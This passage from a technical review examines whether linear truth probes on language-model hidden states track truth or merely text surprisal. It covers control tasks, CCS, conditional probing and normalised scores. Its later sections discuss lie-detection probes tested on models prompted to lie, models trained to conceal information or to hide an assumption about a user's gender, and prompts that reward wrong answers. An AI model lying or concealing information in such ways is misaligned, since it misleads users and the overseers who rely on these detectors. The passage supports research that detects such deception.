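The first version is the most common and the least informative. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of individual examples in a task with three classes. Accuracy averaged 0.332 across 13 models, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 on the real labels. No probe can predict the random label of an example it has never seen, so its accuracy on new examples will be near chance unless the evaluation is flawed. Selectivity is then just the real accuracy minus chance. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) uses a fixed random answer for each question as a control for models that process images and text, and the same problem applies there if the test questions are new.

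Assigning each subject a label gives the probe something useful to memorise. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) suggests how much this could matter. Its dataset has several questions about each of many scientists, and its probes are meant to detect hallucinations. With Llama, a small neural network had an AUROC of 0.904 when questions were divided at random between training and testing, but 0.765 when no scientist appeared in both. Another method hardly changed (0.917 and 0.908). The testing method also differed slightly between the two conditions, so overlap may not explain the whole drop. A per-subject control task on the random split could have shown that the neural network was able to exploit the overlap.

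The better remedy is to use different subjects in the training and test sets, which makes this control unnecessary. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) makes this argument about probes that count the letters in words. If no word is in both sets, a probe can't improve its test score by remembering the labels of the training words.

Objects need to be checked separately, because the same country can appear with new cities. Suppose a dataset's true statements often mention China, because it has many large cities, but its false statements name every country equally often. A probe could then learn that statements ending in "China" tend to be true. A per-object control would show that the probe can memorize such associations, and a classifier trained on the words alone would show whether they help predict which statements are true.

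*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers of this second kind, using short word sequences, on the datasets that Marks and Tegmark used for their truth probes. The classifiers scored close to chance on most of the datasets. In one test, a word classifier trained on statements about cities and their negations scored 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish translations, while the published accuracies of the truth probes were 0.96 and 0.99. This is strong evidence against simple word cues, but the word classifier is not a surprisal baseline. It is trained on only a few statements, so it can't measure how expected "Croatia" is after "Zagreb" unless those statements include that pair.

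### Random directions and Contrast-Consistent Search

Another baseline keeps the real labels but replaces the trained probe with a random direction. It turned out to be important for Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method for finding a truth direction without labels that Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

CCS starts with yes/no questions and writes each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one version is true. It saves the hidden state of each version, then subtracts the average "Yes" state from the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from the "No" states, so that the difference between the two words themselves mostly disappears. A linear probe turns each hidden state into a probability that the version is true. If these probabilities are *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No",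 the search looks for weights that minimise the average of

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which rules out the useless solution of giving 0.5 to everything. The formula doesn't indicate which end of the direction is "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever orientation was more accurate on the test data. Averaged over five models from that period, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

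On some easy datasets, however, untrained random directions averaged about 75% accuracy. Choosing the better orientation guarantees at least 50%, but that alone doesn't explain 75%. Projecting hidden states onto a random direction shrinks the gap between the true and false averages and the spread around them by about the same factor, so a random direction can work well if the gap is large compared with the total spread. Something that matches the labels was therefore very prominent in the hidden states for these datasets. CCS still did better than random directions, but by much less than a comparison with 50% would suggest.

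The direction that CCS found was not unique either. Repeating the search, with each new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, gave more than 20 directions that did about as well on most datasets. These directions probably captured parts of the same separation, because removing just the difference-of-means direction reduced both CCS and logistic regression to chance. Still, finding so many directions undermines any claim that CCS finds *the* direction along which a model represents truth. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reformulates the search to return a set of directions with a consistency score for each, which makes it easier to notice when there are several candidates.

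Random directions don't always do this well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used them to separate test prompts from ordinary user requests, and the AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every layer of six models. The average was bound to be near 0.5, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely and their AUROCs add up to 1. But the individual values were also close to 0.5, which was not guaranteed.

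CCS relies on the idea that few features besides truth are consistent in the required way, but the relative probability of the two answers could be one of them. If a model gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.1, these add up to 1 and the smaller is close to 0, so a probe that read them would satisfy both terms of the CCS loss. Burns and colleagues have some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that CCS just reads the answer the model is about to give. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS could still have been responding to how expected each answer would have been without the misleading examples.

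### Why a surprisal probe can be highly selective

Surprisal is a real property of the text, and hidden states can encode it. A probe can use surprisal without memorising anything, so a control task does not reveal when a probe relies on it.

Suppose a probe recovers only the surprisal of the last word from the hidden state and calls a statement true if the surprisal is low. On an easy dataset, it might be right 95% of the time. If every country is then given a random label and the probe is retrained, its accuracy falls to about 50%, because a single number is not enough to identify the country. The selectivity is therefore 45 points. A probe that responded only to truth could have the same two scores. Restricting the probe's capacity wouldn't distinguish the two, since a cut-off on one number is about as simple as a probe can be. Measuring description length wouldn't either, because it takes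 few examples to find the cut-off.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* recovers much of text probability from hidden states. It also reports that adding text probabilities to a grammaticality probe that already had the hidden states helped very little. Another approach is to look for surprisal directly. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) groups hidden states by quantities such as the surprisal of the latest token and averages each group. Comparing the line through these averages with a truth direction would be an easy first check.

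High selectivity is good evidence that the real labels were easier to learn from the hidden states than random labels. They may have been easier because the hidden states encode truth, surprisal or anything else that matches the labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), goes too far when it says that high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because the hidden states genuinely encode the target property. The same survey warns that probes can rely on features that are merely correlated with the target.

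*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a case in which visible features of an answer predicted its correctness better than probes did. Models wrote out conclusions, and probes on their hidden states seemed to predict which were correct. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the probes' AUROC was 0.818 under strict marking and 0.837 under lenient marking. A baseline with ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness, reached 0.947 and 0.970. The models usually failed by writing fragments, so wrong answers could often be recognised from the text alone. A control task with random labels would probably not have revealed this, since the probes could have detected incomplete answers without memorising any of them.

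### Adapting the control to the confound

A control task can rule out more if it targets the specific alternative explanation. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this for a different problem. They took hidden states from the reasoning a model writes before its answer and inserted each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. Some insertions produced the correct answer, and the researchers trained a probe to predict from a hidden state whether inserting it would succeed. Hidden states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the probe might have been estimating only the state's position in the reasoning.

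They used two controls. The first gives all hidden states at the same position the same random label, which is Hewitt and Liang's construction with positions in place of words. The second shuffles the real labels among the hidden states at each position. This preserves each position's success rate, so the control probe can learn those rates but nothing about which hidden states succeed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probe's AUROC averaged 0.836 over 25 tasks, and the two controls averaged 0.615 and 0.552. Position therefore explains only a small part of the result. The controls also exposed a failure with Qwen 2.5 7B. On a set of questions about causes, the real probe scored 0.524, no better than the first control.

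Researchers can adapt the second control to surprisal by sorting the statements into narrow bands of surprisal, shuffling the true/false labels within each band, and training and testing a control probe on the shuffled labels. Each band keeps its share of true statements, so a probe that uses only surprisal should do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. The imaginary probe with a selectivity of 45 points would then have a selectivity of about 0, while a probe that detects truth would still do better on the real labels. Conditional probing tests for the same advantage without bands, by measuring how much hidden states improve a prediction that already uses surprisal.

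The control accounts only for the measure of surprisal that defines the bands, such as the sentence average or the surprisal of the last word. It also needs bands that contain both true and false statements. If every statement in a band is true, shuffling the labels changes nothing, and that band can't help separate truth from surprisal.

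## How can one measure what a probe adds beyond surprisal?

Shuffling labels within bands of surprisal is a control on how the probe learns. Researchers can also train a classifier on surprisal alone, test the probe on statements for which surprisal is useless or misleading, or give the probe surprisal as an extra input.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 statements, half of them true. Of the 500 true statements, 400 are typical, like "The city of Zagreb is in Croatia", and 100 are atypical, like "Snow has fallen in the Sahara". Of the 500 false statements, 100 are typical and 400 are atypical. One probe, the typicality reader, labels a statement true whenever it is typical. Another, the truth reader, responds to truth itself but is wrong on a random 10% of statements, typical or not. On the whole collection, the typicality reader scores 80% and the truth reader 90%. Neither score alone is enough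 to tell which kind of probe produced it.

### A classifier that gets only surprisal

The simplest design is to train a second classifier on the same statements and labels as the truth probe, but with surprisal as its only input. Its inputs could include the summed surprisal, the mean per token and the surprisal of the word that makes the statement true or false, so that researchers don't have to choose one measure in advance. Its score on held-out statements is the surprisal baseline. Researchers who test the probe on a new topic should test this classifier there too, without refitting it.

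In the example, the baseline is 80%. A probe that also scores 80% may only detect typicality, although a probe that detects truth with a 20% error rate would get the same score. A probe that scores 90% has something the classifier lacks, but this could just be a better measure of surprisal. Logistic regression applies a cut-off to a weighted sum of its inputs, but truth may depend on surprisal in a less regular way. For instance, very low surprisal might indicate clichés and popular misconceptions as well as facts. A more flexible classifier, or one that is given the surprisal of every word, makes the baseline harder to beat.

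It also helps to look for tasks where the probe does better than text probability and tasks where it does worse. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, the probe was better than mean log probability at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but worse at separating plausible from implausible ones. A probe that only tracked log probability would not produce this reversal. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and log probability was also low to moderate, from 0.09 to 0.47 across six models and three test sets. On its own, the low correlation would be weaker evidence, because random errors in a probe's scores also lower it.

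### Test statements for which surprisal is useless or misleading

Changing the test statements makes the two readers' accuracies differ much more. If the test has 100 statements from each of the four groups, typicality no longer predicts truth, and the typicality reader's accuracy falls to 50%. If the test has only atypical truths and typical falsehoods, the typicality reader is wrong every time. The table also includes a mixed reader, which follows typicality on a random half of the statements and agrees with the truth reader on the rest.

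| Test statements | Typicality reader | Truth reader | Mixed reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| 100 from each group | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Atypical truths and typical falsehoods only | 0% | 90% | 45% |

On the whole collection, the mixed reader scores almost as well as the truth reader. On the misleading statements it scores below chance, even though half of its answers are based on truth. So a probe that scores below 50% on such a test may still use truth, and one that scores somewhat above 50% may still use typicality. Of the 1,000 statements, the matched test keeps only 400 and the misleading test only 200.

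With real statements, surprisal is continuous, so matching takes more work. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) started from a collection that Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023. Many of its false statements came from random substitutions, which produced odd sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio and colleagues kept the templates but filled each one with every alternative value in the collection. They then computed the perplexity of each false version with the model to be probed (Llama 2 7B or OPT-6.7B). They kept the versions whose perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true statement and drew one at random, favouring low perplexities.

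This rule sets an upper limit but no lower one, and the false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones. A surprisal classifier might therefore beat chance on the new sets by labelling the less surprising statements false. Anyone who builds a matched set should run the surprisal baseline on it, using several measures of surprisal, and check that the scores are close to 50%. Matching can also create new cues. Servedio and colleagues noticed that some values had low perplexity under the models whatever the subject was. Those values may be overrepresented among the false statements, and a probe could learn to recognise them.

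Negating the statements is the easiest way to make likelihood a misleading guide to truth. For statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text, which fell to −0.63 after they inserted "not". For Spanish translations, the correlation was 0.95 without "not" and −0.89 with it. If a probe trained on ordinary statements has an AUROC below 0.5 on negated ones, it is probably tracking likelihood or something that changes with it. Its output might depend on how closely two names are associated, or might not change when "not" is added.

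A prompt can also make a wrong answer more likely than the correct one, without any change to the statement. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) does this with prompts that contain several wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers. An AUROC below 0.5 then suggests that a probe tracks likelihood, but the wrong answer also complies with the rule, so the probe might be tracking compliance.

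von Klinski and colleagues have a separate test for compliance. They ask, for example, for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer "(13)" breaks the formatting instruction, while the incorrect answer "[11]" follows it. The two tests can give very different results, and one probe had an AUROC of 0.982 on the likelihood test and 0.070 on the compliance test.

Misleading statements are useful in training as well. Marks and Tegmark reason that when two names are closely associated, an ordinary statement linking them tends to be true and its negation false, so a probe trained on both cannot rely on the association. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe partly on questions with a system prompt instructing the model to give the incorrect answer. The model gave the false answer more than 99% of the probability it divided between the two candidates. They acknowledge that a good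 score on the likelihood test is not very surprising after such training. Testing the probe on a kind of misleading statement that was not in its training data is more informative.

### A probe trained on likelihood

One can also train a probe on hidden states to detect how likely a text is, then test how well it separates true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark assembled 10,000 nonfactual texts, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, as ranked by LLaMA-13B. They trained probes on the hidden states of LLaMA-2 models to distinguish the two kinds of ending, then tested the probes on their truth datasets.

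A likelihood probe has the same kind of input and the same number of weights as a truth probe, so it is in some ways a fairer comparison than a classifier that gets three surprisal values. If the likelihood probe separates true from false statements as well as the truth probe does, there is little reason to think the truth probe detects anything beyond likelihood.

A poor result from the likelihood probe is harder to interpret. Likelihood may not separate the true statements from the false ones, or what the probe learned from ordinary text may not transfer to short factual statements. One can check by measuring how well the probe's scores predict surprisal on the truth datasets. If they predict it well and the probe still can't tell true from false, the truth probe must be using something other than likelihood.

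### Conditional probing

None of these designs measures how much the hidden state adds for someone who already has the surprisal values. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a method that does. Let *B* be the surprisal measures and *h* the hidden state. One trains a probe on both, joined into a single list [*B*; *h*], and another on [*B*; 0], where zeros take the place of the hidden state. The result is

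gain = Perf([*B*; *h*]) − Perf([*B*; 0]),

where Perf is performance on held-out statements.

With the right measure of performance, the gain is an amount of information. Let *Y* be the true/false label and *V* the family of probes under consideration, such as all linear ones. As with description length, a probe that gives the correct label a probability *p* has a loss of −log₂ *p* bits. The uncertainty that *B* leaves about *Y* is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach:

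H_V(*Y* | *B*) = minimum over *f* in *V* of the average of −log₂ *f*(correct label | *B*).

Adding the hidden state to the input gives H_V(*Y* | *B*, *h*) in the same way. The usable conditional information is the reduction in uncertainty:

I_V(*h* → *Y* | *B*) = H_V(*Y* | *B*) − H_V(*Y* | *B*, *h*).

If Perf is the negative average loss, so that higher is better, then Perf([*B*; 0]) estimates −H_V(*Y* | *B*) and Perf([*B*; *h*]) estimates −H_V(*Y* | *B*, *h*). Subtracting the first from the second gives an estimate of I_V(*h* → *Y* | *B*).

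The restriction to a family of probes is essential. The argument by Pimentel and colleagues implies that without it, even an untrained model's hidden states would seem to supply all the missing information.

In the example, *B* records whether a statement is typical, and *h* contains the truth reader's verdict. Once we know that a statement is typical, the probability that it is true is 0.8, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. An atypical statement leaves the same amount. The truth reader agrees with the verdict from typicality on 74% of statements, and that verdict then has a probability of 0.97 of being right. On the other 26% they disagree, and the probability drops to 0.31. The uncertainty is 0.18 bits in the first case and 0.89 in the second, so the average is

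0.74 × 0.18 + 0.26 × 0.89 = 0.36 bits.

The truth reader therefore adds 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36 bits.

A more common practice is to score the hidden state and the baseline separately and subtract. Alone, the truth reader supplies 0.53 bits and typicality supplies 0.28, so simple subtraction gives 0.25. It is lower because it estimates

H_V(*Y* | *B*) − H_V(*Y* | *h*),

where the last term is the uncertainty left by the hidden state alone. Simple subtraction therefore falls short of the conditional gain by H_V(*Y* | *h*) − H_V(*Y* | *B*, *h*), which is what surprisal would add to the hidden state. In effect, it penalises the hidden state for lacking information that the baseline already supplies.

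The penalty can even make the measured gain from a useful hidden state negative. Suppose that one entry of the hidden state is 1 for atypical truths, −1 for typical falsehoods and 0 for all other statements. On its own, this entry reveals whether a statement is true for only 200 of the 1,000 statements. It leaves 0.80 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.72 for typicality, so simple subtraction gives −0.08 bits. But a linear probe that gets both the entry and typicality can classify every statement correctly, so the conditional gain is the full 0.72 bits.

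Hewitt and colleagues considered a similar case, in which a representation encodes parts of speech only where the word itself doesn't determine them. In experiments with ELMo, they measured how much information about parts of speech each layer adds to the input word vectors. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent decline between the layers was a loss of information that the word vectors already contained.

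The two methods agree when the hidden state already contains everything useful in the baseline. This may be common with surprisal, since the probe in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* improved little when given text probabilities.

The measure of performance also matters. The truth reader adds 10 percentage points of accuracy whichever method one uses. When the two verdicts differ, the truth reader's is still more likely to be correct, so typicality affects how confident one should be in the answer but never changes it.

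In principle, the conditional gain can't be negative, because a probe could always give the hidden state a weight of zero, but an estimate from limited data can be. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) defines the information that a learner can extract after seeing a given number of examples, which can be negative when an input misleads the learner. In the paper's experiments with very little data, learners that used BERT's large vectors overfitted and made worse predictions than a learner that only tracked how often each label occurred.

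A truth probe with thousands of inputs and 1,600 statements faces the same danger. A gain near or below zero may mean that there were too few statements. Plotting the gain against the number of training statements, as Pimentel and Cotterell do with their measure, would show whether it is still rising. Exempting the surprisal measures from the penalty on large weights may also help, so that the larger probe doesn't lose information that the smaller one uses.

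A positive gain shows that the hidden state contains information relevant to the label that the probe could not get from *B*. That information could be something other than truth, such as the surprisal of words that *B* leaves out, or the statement's topic if some topics have more true statements than others. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes it as an established finding that hidden states contain information beyond the model's next-token predictions, so one should expect some gain for many properties.

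### Why a raw score has no fixed meaning

A gain of 0.36 bits may sound small, but only 0.72 bits were missing, so the truth reader supplied half of what it could have. *How High Is 0.6?*, published in October 2026, makes this kind of comparison systematic. It places each probe score between a floor, which is the best score possible from a declared set of simple inputs, and a ceiling, which is the best score possible from everything the model received. The difference between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is

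U = (R²_probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a set of predictions accounts for. For categories such as true and false, the paper uses accuracy instead. A probe that predicts only as well as the simple inputs has a U of 0, and one that recovers all the available information has a U of 1.

A raw score means different things on different datasets because the floor and the ceiling vary. In one of the paper's examples, a probe of scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, predicted a statistical property of genes with an R² of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. A technical variable, how deeply the laboratory had sequenced each cell, gave 0.60 on the first dataset and only 0.13 on the second. The values of U were similar, at 0.57 and 0.52, although the raw scores suggest that the model represents the property much better in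 the first dataset.

A falling score can mislead in the same way. The paper also reports probes of small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies. The probes predicted a quantity that the transformers needed to weight the studies correctly. On a noisier kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and U hardly changed (0.78 and 0.82). Conditional probing alone would have suggested that the representation had become much worse, because with linear probes the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31. But the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33.

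Headroom vanishes if every true statement in a dataset is more expected than every false one, because the floor is then so high that a probe can add nothing to surprisal. It can also vanish if the input doesn't determine the answer, which lowers the ceiling. For truth, the paper sets the ceiling at 1, because a statement and the state of the world together determine whether the statement is true. This choice can only lower U, and may lower it considerably if the statements concern obscure facts that the model had no chance to learn.

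In the invented example, the floor is 0.80 and the truth reader's U is (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.5. On the matched test, the floor is 0.50 and U is 0.8. U changes with the test set even though the probe's error rate stays at 10%, because those errors are a larger share of the gap between the floor and a perfect score when the floor is higher. On the misleading statements the floor is 0, and the paper recommends reporting raw scores instead of U when the floor is well below chance. U is also unstable when the floor is very high. A probe that predicts a chatbot user's level of education scored about one percentage point below a floor of 0.97, which gave a U of −0.24.

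### Whose surprisal?

*How High Is 0.6?* recommends reporting a series of baselines, each using more information than the last, when no single one is clearly right. This is good advice for truth probes because surprisal has to be computed from a particular model or corpus, and that choice can decide the result.

The natural source of surprisal values is the model under study, since a probe on its hidden states is most likely to pick up that model's expectations. But the model may assign high surprisal to "Japan" after "The city of Zagreb is in" because it has learned that Zagreb is in Croatia. Because the surprisal results from the knowledge, a researcher who removes everything that surprisal can predict also removes the knowledge. Statisticians call this over-control. If a drug prevents heart attacks by lowering blood pressure, a study that compares only patients with equal blood pressure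 will show no benefit from the drug.

If a model has learned every fact in a dataset and its surprisal perfectly separates the true statements from the false ones, surprisal leaves 0 bits of uncertainty about whether a statement is true. A probe on the hidden state then can't add any information, even if the hidden state represents truth clearly. A model that had only learned which names appear together could produce the same result.

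There are reasons to expect knowledge to affect surprisal. Katz suggests that a model's internal representations of the world may inform its token predictions, so surprisal offers an indirect way to study them. Tracking truth can also help a model predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event. About 2.1% of the mentions with a definite label were false. Two mentions from the same article were both false in 0.09% of cases, about twice the rate expected if falsehoods were scattered at random. A model that detects one false claim should therefore assign a higher probability to others, so training can favor an internal representation of truth.

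Some studies thus treat token probability as a rival explanation, while others treat it as evidence of knowledge. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures what a model knows both with scores from token probabilities and with a probe on hidden states, and compares the two. Servedio and colleagues use perplexity for both purposes. They treat low perplexity on the true statement as a sign that the model knows the fact, and keep only facts whose true version is among the 10% of candidates with the lowest perplexity. They then require each remaining fact to have a false version with nearly the same perplexity.

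The second requirement works against the first. In a seven-token sentence whose true and false endings have the same number of tokens, a perplexity ratio below 1.1 means that the false ending is more than 1/1.1⁷, or 51%, as probable as the true one. If a model is confident that Zagreb is in Croatia, no other country will be probable enough, so the method has no false statement to pair with the true one. This leaves only facts about which the model is uncertain. Servedio and colleagues wanted such facts because they were simulating situations in which a model might make something up. But a probe may do badly on such a set either because it depended on surprisal or because the model didn't know the facts.

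Corpus counts avoid over-control by the model because no model produces them. For example, one could count how often "Zagreb" appears near each country's name in a large corpus. These counts still partly reflect truth, because true pairings recur. They are also a crude measure of typicality, because a model can assign a sentence high probability even if nobody has written those words together before.

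A smaller language model is a compromise as a baseline. It has learned grammar, topics and common associations, and unless it is very small, it has probably also learned where Zagreb is. Controlling for its surprisal therefore removes knowledge that is easy to acquire and leaves knowledge that only the larger model has. Researchers can try several sizes, or choose facts that the smaller model gets wrong when asked directly. Using a different model is not enough by itself, because it may be as large as the probed model. LLaMA-13B, which ranked the endings for the likelihood probes, had about as many parameters as one of the models Marks and Tegmark probed.

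| Source of surprisal | If hidden states add information | If hidden states add nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus counts | They contain more than the counted associations. This may be truth or a better estimate of typicality. | Simple associations are enough to explain the probe's score. |
| A smaller model | They contain facts that the smaller model lacks, or finer expectations about text. | Typicality is enough to explain the score, unless the smaller model knows the same facts. |
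| The model itself | The probe has access to more than the likelihood of the text. This may be truth or something that accompanies it. | Either there is no separate truth signal, or the model's probabilities already express all of its relevant knowledge. |

The last column assumes there were enough statements to detect a gain. Among these baselines, finding no gain over corpus counts is the strongest evidence against the claim that a probe detects truth, while a gain over the model's own surprisal is the strongest evidence for it. If a probe improves on corpus counts and the smaller model's surprisal but not on the model's own, the model's knowledge may be shaping its predictions, or the larger model may just have a better sense of what people write.

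Misleading test statements can help because they make surprisal and truth disagree, rather than removing what the two share. In the prompts by von Klinski and colleagues, the examples and the scoring rule make the false answer likely, even if the model has learned the correct fact. A probe that still ranks the true answer higher can't be tracking the answer's probability in that context, but it might be tracking how probable the answer would have been without the prompt. Negated statements help test for this, since a false one such as "The city of Zagreb is not in Croatia" can be the more expected sentence even without a prompt.

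## Do truth probes beat baselines built from text probability?

Several truth probes beat these baselines. They rank true statements above false ones even when the false ones are more probable, which a probe that detected only likelihood could not do. Many other probes fail this test, and some that pass it fail when researchers reverse the usual link between truth and another property. Much of the difference between probes comes from the statements used to train them.

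### Likelihood probes and negated statements

An early test of this kind, from 2023, used LLaMA-2 models, which are now obsolete. Marks and Tegmark trained their likelihood probes on texts that LLaMA-13B generated freely, up to 100 tokens long, and then picked a likely or an unlikely last token for each. The texts include part of a market report about sweaters and part of a programmer's question about Python. The label doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a probe trained on it can learn about likelihood but not about truth.

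These probes were accurate on some factual datasets, such as the Spanish translations, where truth and log probability are closely correlated. They did worse than chance on others, especially where the correlation is negative. The success on translations shows that what the probes learned from ordinary text carried over to short factual statements. They therefore probably failed elsewhere because they were still detecting likelihood, which was a poor predictor of truth on those datasets.

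The correlations also give a rough idea of how well a surprisal baseline would have done. Suppose that half the statements are true, and that the log probabilities of the true and false statements follow two bell curves of equal width. If *r* is the correlation, a cut-off halfway between the two curves that treats the more probable statements as true has an accuracy of

Φ(*r* / √(1 − *r*²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above its mean.

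| Dataset | Correlation between truth and log probability | Estimated accuracy of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.85 | 95% |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 | almost 100% |
| Negated city locations | −0.63 | 21% |
| Negated Spanish translations | −0.89 | 3% |

High accuracy on ordinary city statements or translations is therefore no evidence that a probe detects more than likelihood. Marks and Tegmark report that probes trained on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations in the two larger LLaMA-2 models. The probes generalised well across topics, but likelihood alone would have been at least as accurate on those translations.

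The negated translations are a much better test. Truth probes trained on city statements and their negations scored 0.96 to 0.99 on them, while likelihood would score an estimated 0.03. The probes might still be detecting how closely two words are associated and reversing the result when the sentence contains "not". But a linear probe can't make that reversal itself, so the model must already have combined the association with the negation. In sentences this simple, that combination is hard to distinguish from truth.

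A model can learn factual associations without learning to separate true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, a one-layer toy model memorised individual facts within a few training steps but only much later learned to separate true from false linearly.

The likelihood probe has some weaknesses as a baseline. Its training texts differ only in how expected the last token is, so it may miss other kinds of typicality, such as how often people make a whole claim. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their statements can't separate what is true from what people commonly believe. Finally, shifting hidden states along the likelihood direction changed the models' true/false judgments surprisingly often, given how badly that direction classified statements.

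### What the words alone give away

The word classifier in *How High Is 0.6?* was close to chance on most of these datasets, but it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the number comparisons. These use numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. If the first number is in the nineties, "*x* is larger than *y*" is true about 91% of the time. A classifier can learn nearly the whole task by giving larger numbers a higher weight when they come first and a lower weight when they come second. A truth probe trained and tested on these comparisons therefore shows very little.

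The low scores on city statements are partly due to careful design. Marks and Tegmark drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that sentences ending in "China" would not be mostly true.

Word cues from one dataset are rarely useful in another. The word classifier trained on the number comparisons scored 0.49 on Spanish translations, while the published truth probes scored 0.97. The probes' normalised score *U* is 0.94, so they closed nearly all of the gap between the word classifier's score and a perfect score. This rules out word cues as the explanation, but the correlation of 0.95 implies that likelihood could still explain the result. On negated translations, where *U* is as high as 0.98, neither word cues nor likelihood can explain the result.

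### Probes and the model's own answers

A more direct baseline also uses output probabilities: it asks the model a question and checks which answer the model assigns the higher probability. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared this baseline in *Cognitive Dissonance* with linear probes trained on the hidden state after a question and a candidate answer. They used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both long superseded, and three datasets: yes/no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with one wrong alternative (SciQ), and true and false assertions written by crowd workers (CREAK). The table gives accuracies in percent.

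| Model and method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, answer probability | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-J, answer probability | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |

The probes beat the baseline every time, but the large gaps are all on CREAK, where the answer probabilities were close to chance. A 20-point gap over a baseline that poor is weak evidence about what the hidden states contain. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt for each experiment and thought that better ones probably exist, especially for CREAK.

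The comparison was also uneven because the probes were trained on many labelled examples, while the answer probabilities used none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on labelled questions and answers, its answer probabilities beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe still led by 1.7 points on BoolQ.

They attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. A well-calibrated method is right, for example, on 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%. The models often gave high probabilities to wrong answers when the probes were unsure. Some people had described cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong as lying. These cases were rare except on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors.

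Averaging the probe's probabilities with those of the model raised accuracy in four of the six cases, with the largest gain for GPT-J on SciQ (from 88.6% to 90.5%). So the answer probabilities contained information that the probe had missed. Liu and colleagues infer that hidden states must encode some of this information nonlinearly. Another possible reason is that a model computes an answer's probability before processing the answer, while the probe's input came from afterwards.

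Cooney and colleagues made a related comparison in 2026 with much newer models. Their log-probability classifier follows a method from 2023. After the model makes a statement, they ask it 50 unrelated yes/no questions and record how much more log probability it gives "yes" than "no" for each one. Logistic regression on these 50 numbers then predicts whether the statement was a lie. The classifier ignores how probable the statement was, so it is not a surprisal baseline, but the comparison does test whether hidden states help a detector more than output probabilities do.

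Truth probes did not beat a log-probability classifier at detecting lies that a prompt had asked for. The classifier's median balanced accuracy was 0.85, the same as one of the two probes on hidden states and slightly better than the other (0.81). Its AUROC was 0.93, against 0.91 and 0.87 for the probes. In a separate comparison, Cooney and colleagues asked the same 50 questions but trained the classifier on the resulting hidden states instead of the log probabilities, and its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.76. The model computes its output probabilities from the hidden states, so the hidden states presumably contain the same information, and the fall may be due to overfitting.

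On models trained to conceal something, the log-probability classifier's balanced accuracy dropped to chance (0.50), while the two probes reached 0.52 and 0.65. The AUROCs suggest a larger advantage for hidden states, with 0.75 for both probes and 0.62 for the classifier. The probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 therefore had useful scores but a badly placed cut-off. Cooney and colleagues had set each detector's cut-off to flag 1% of ordinary replies, which didn't suit the trained models.

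When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to make a model hide what it assumed about the user's gender, the log-probability classifier and the weaker probe were again close to chance. The other probe, which takes its input from the model's answer to the question "Did you lie?", still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85.

### When the likelier answer is false

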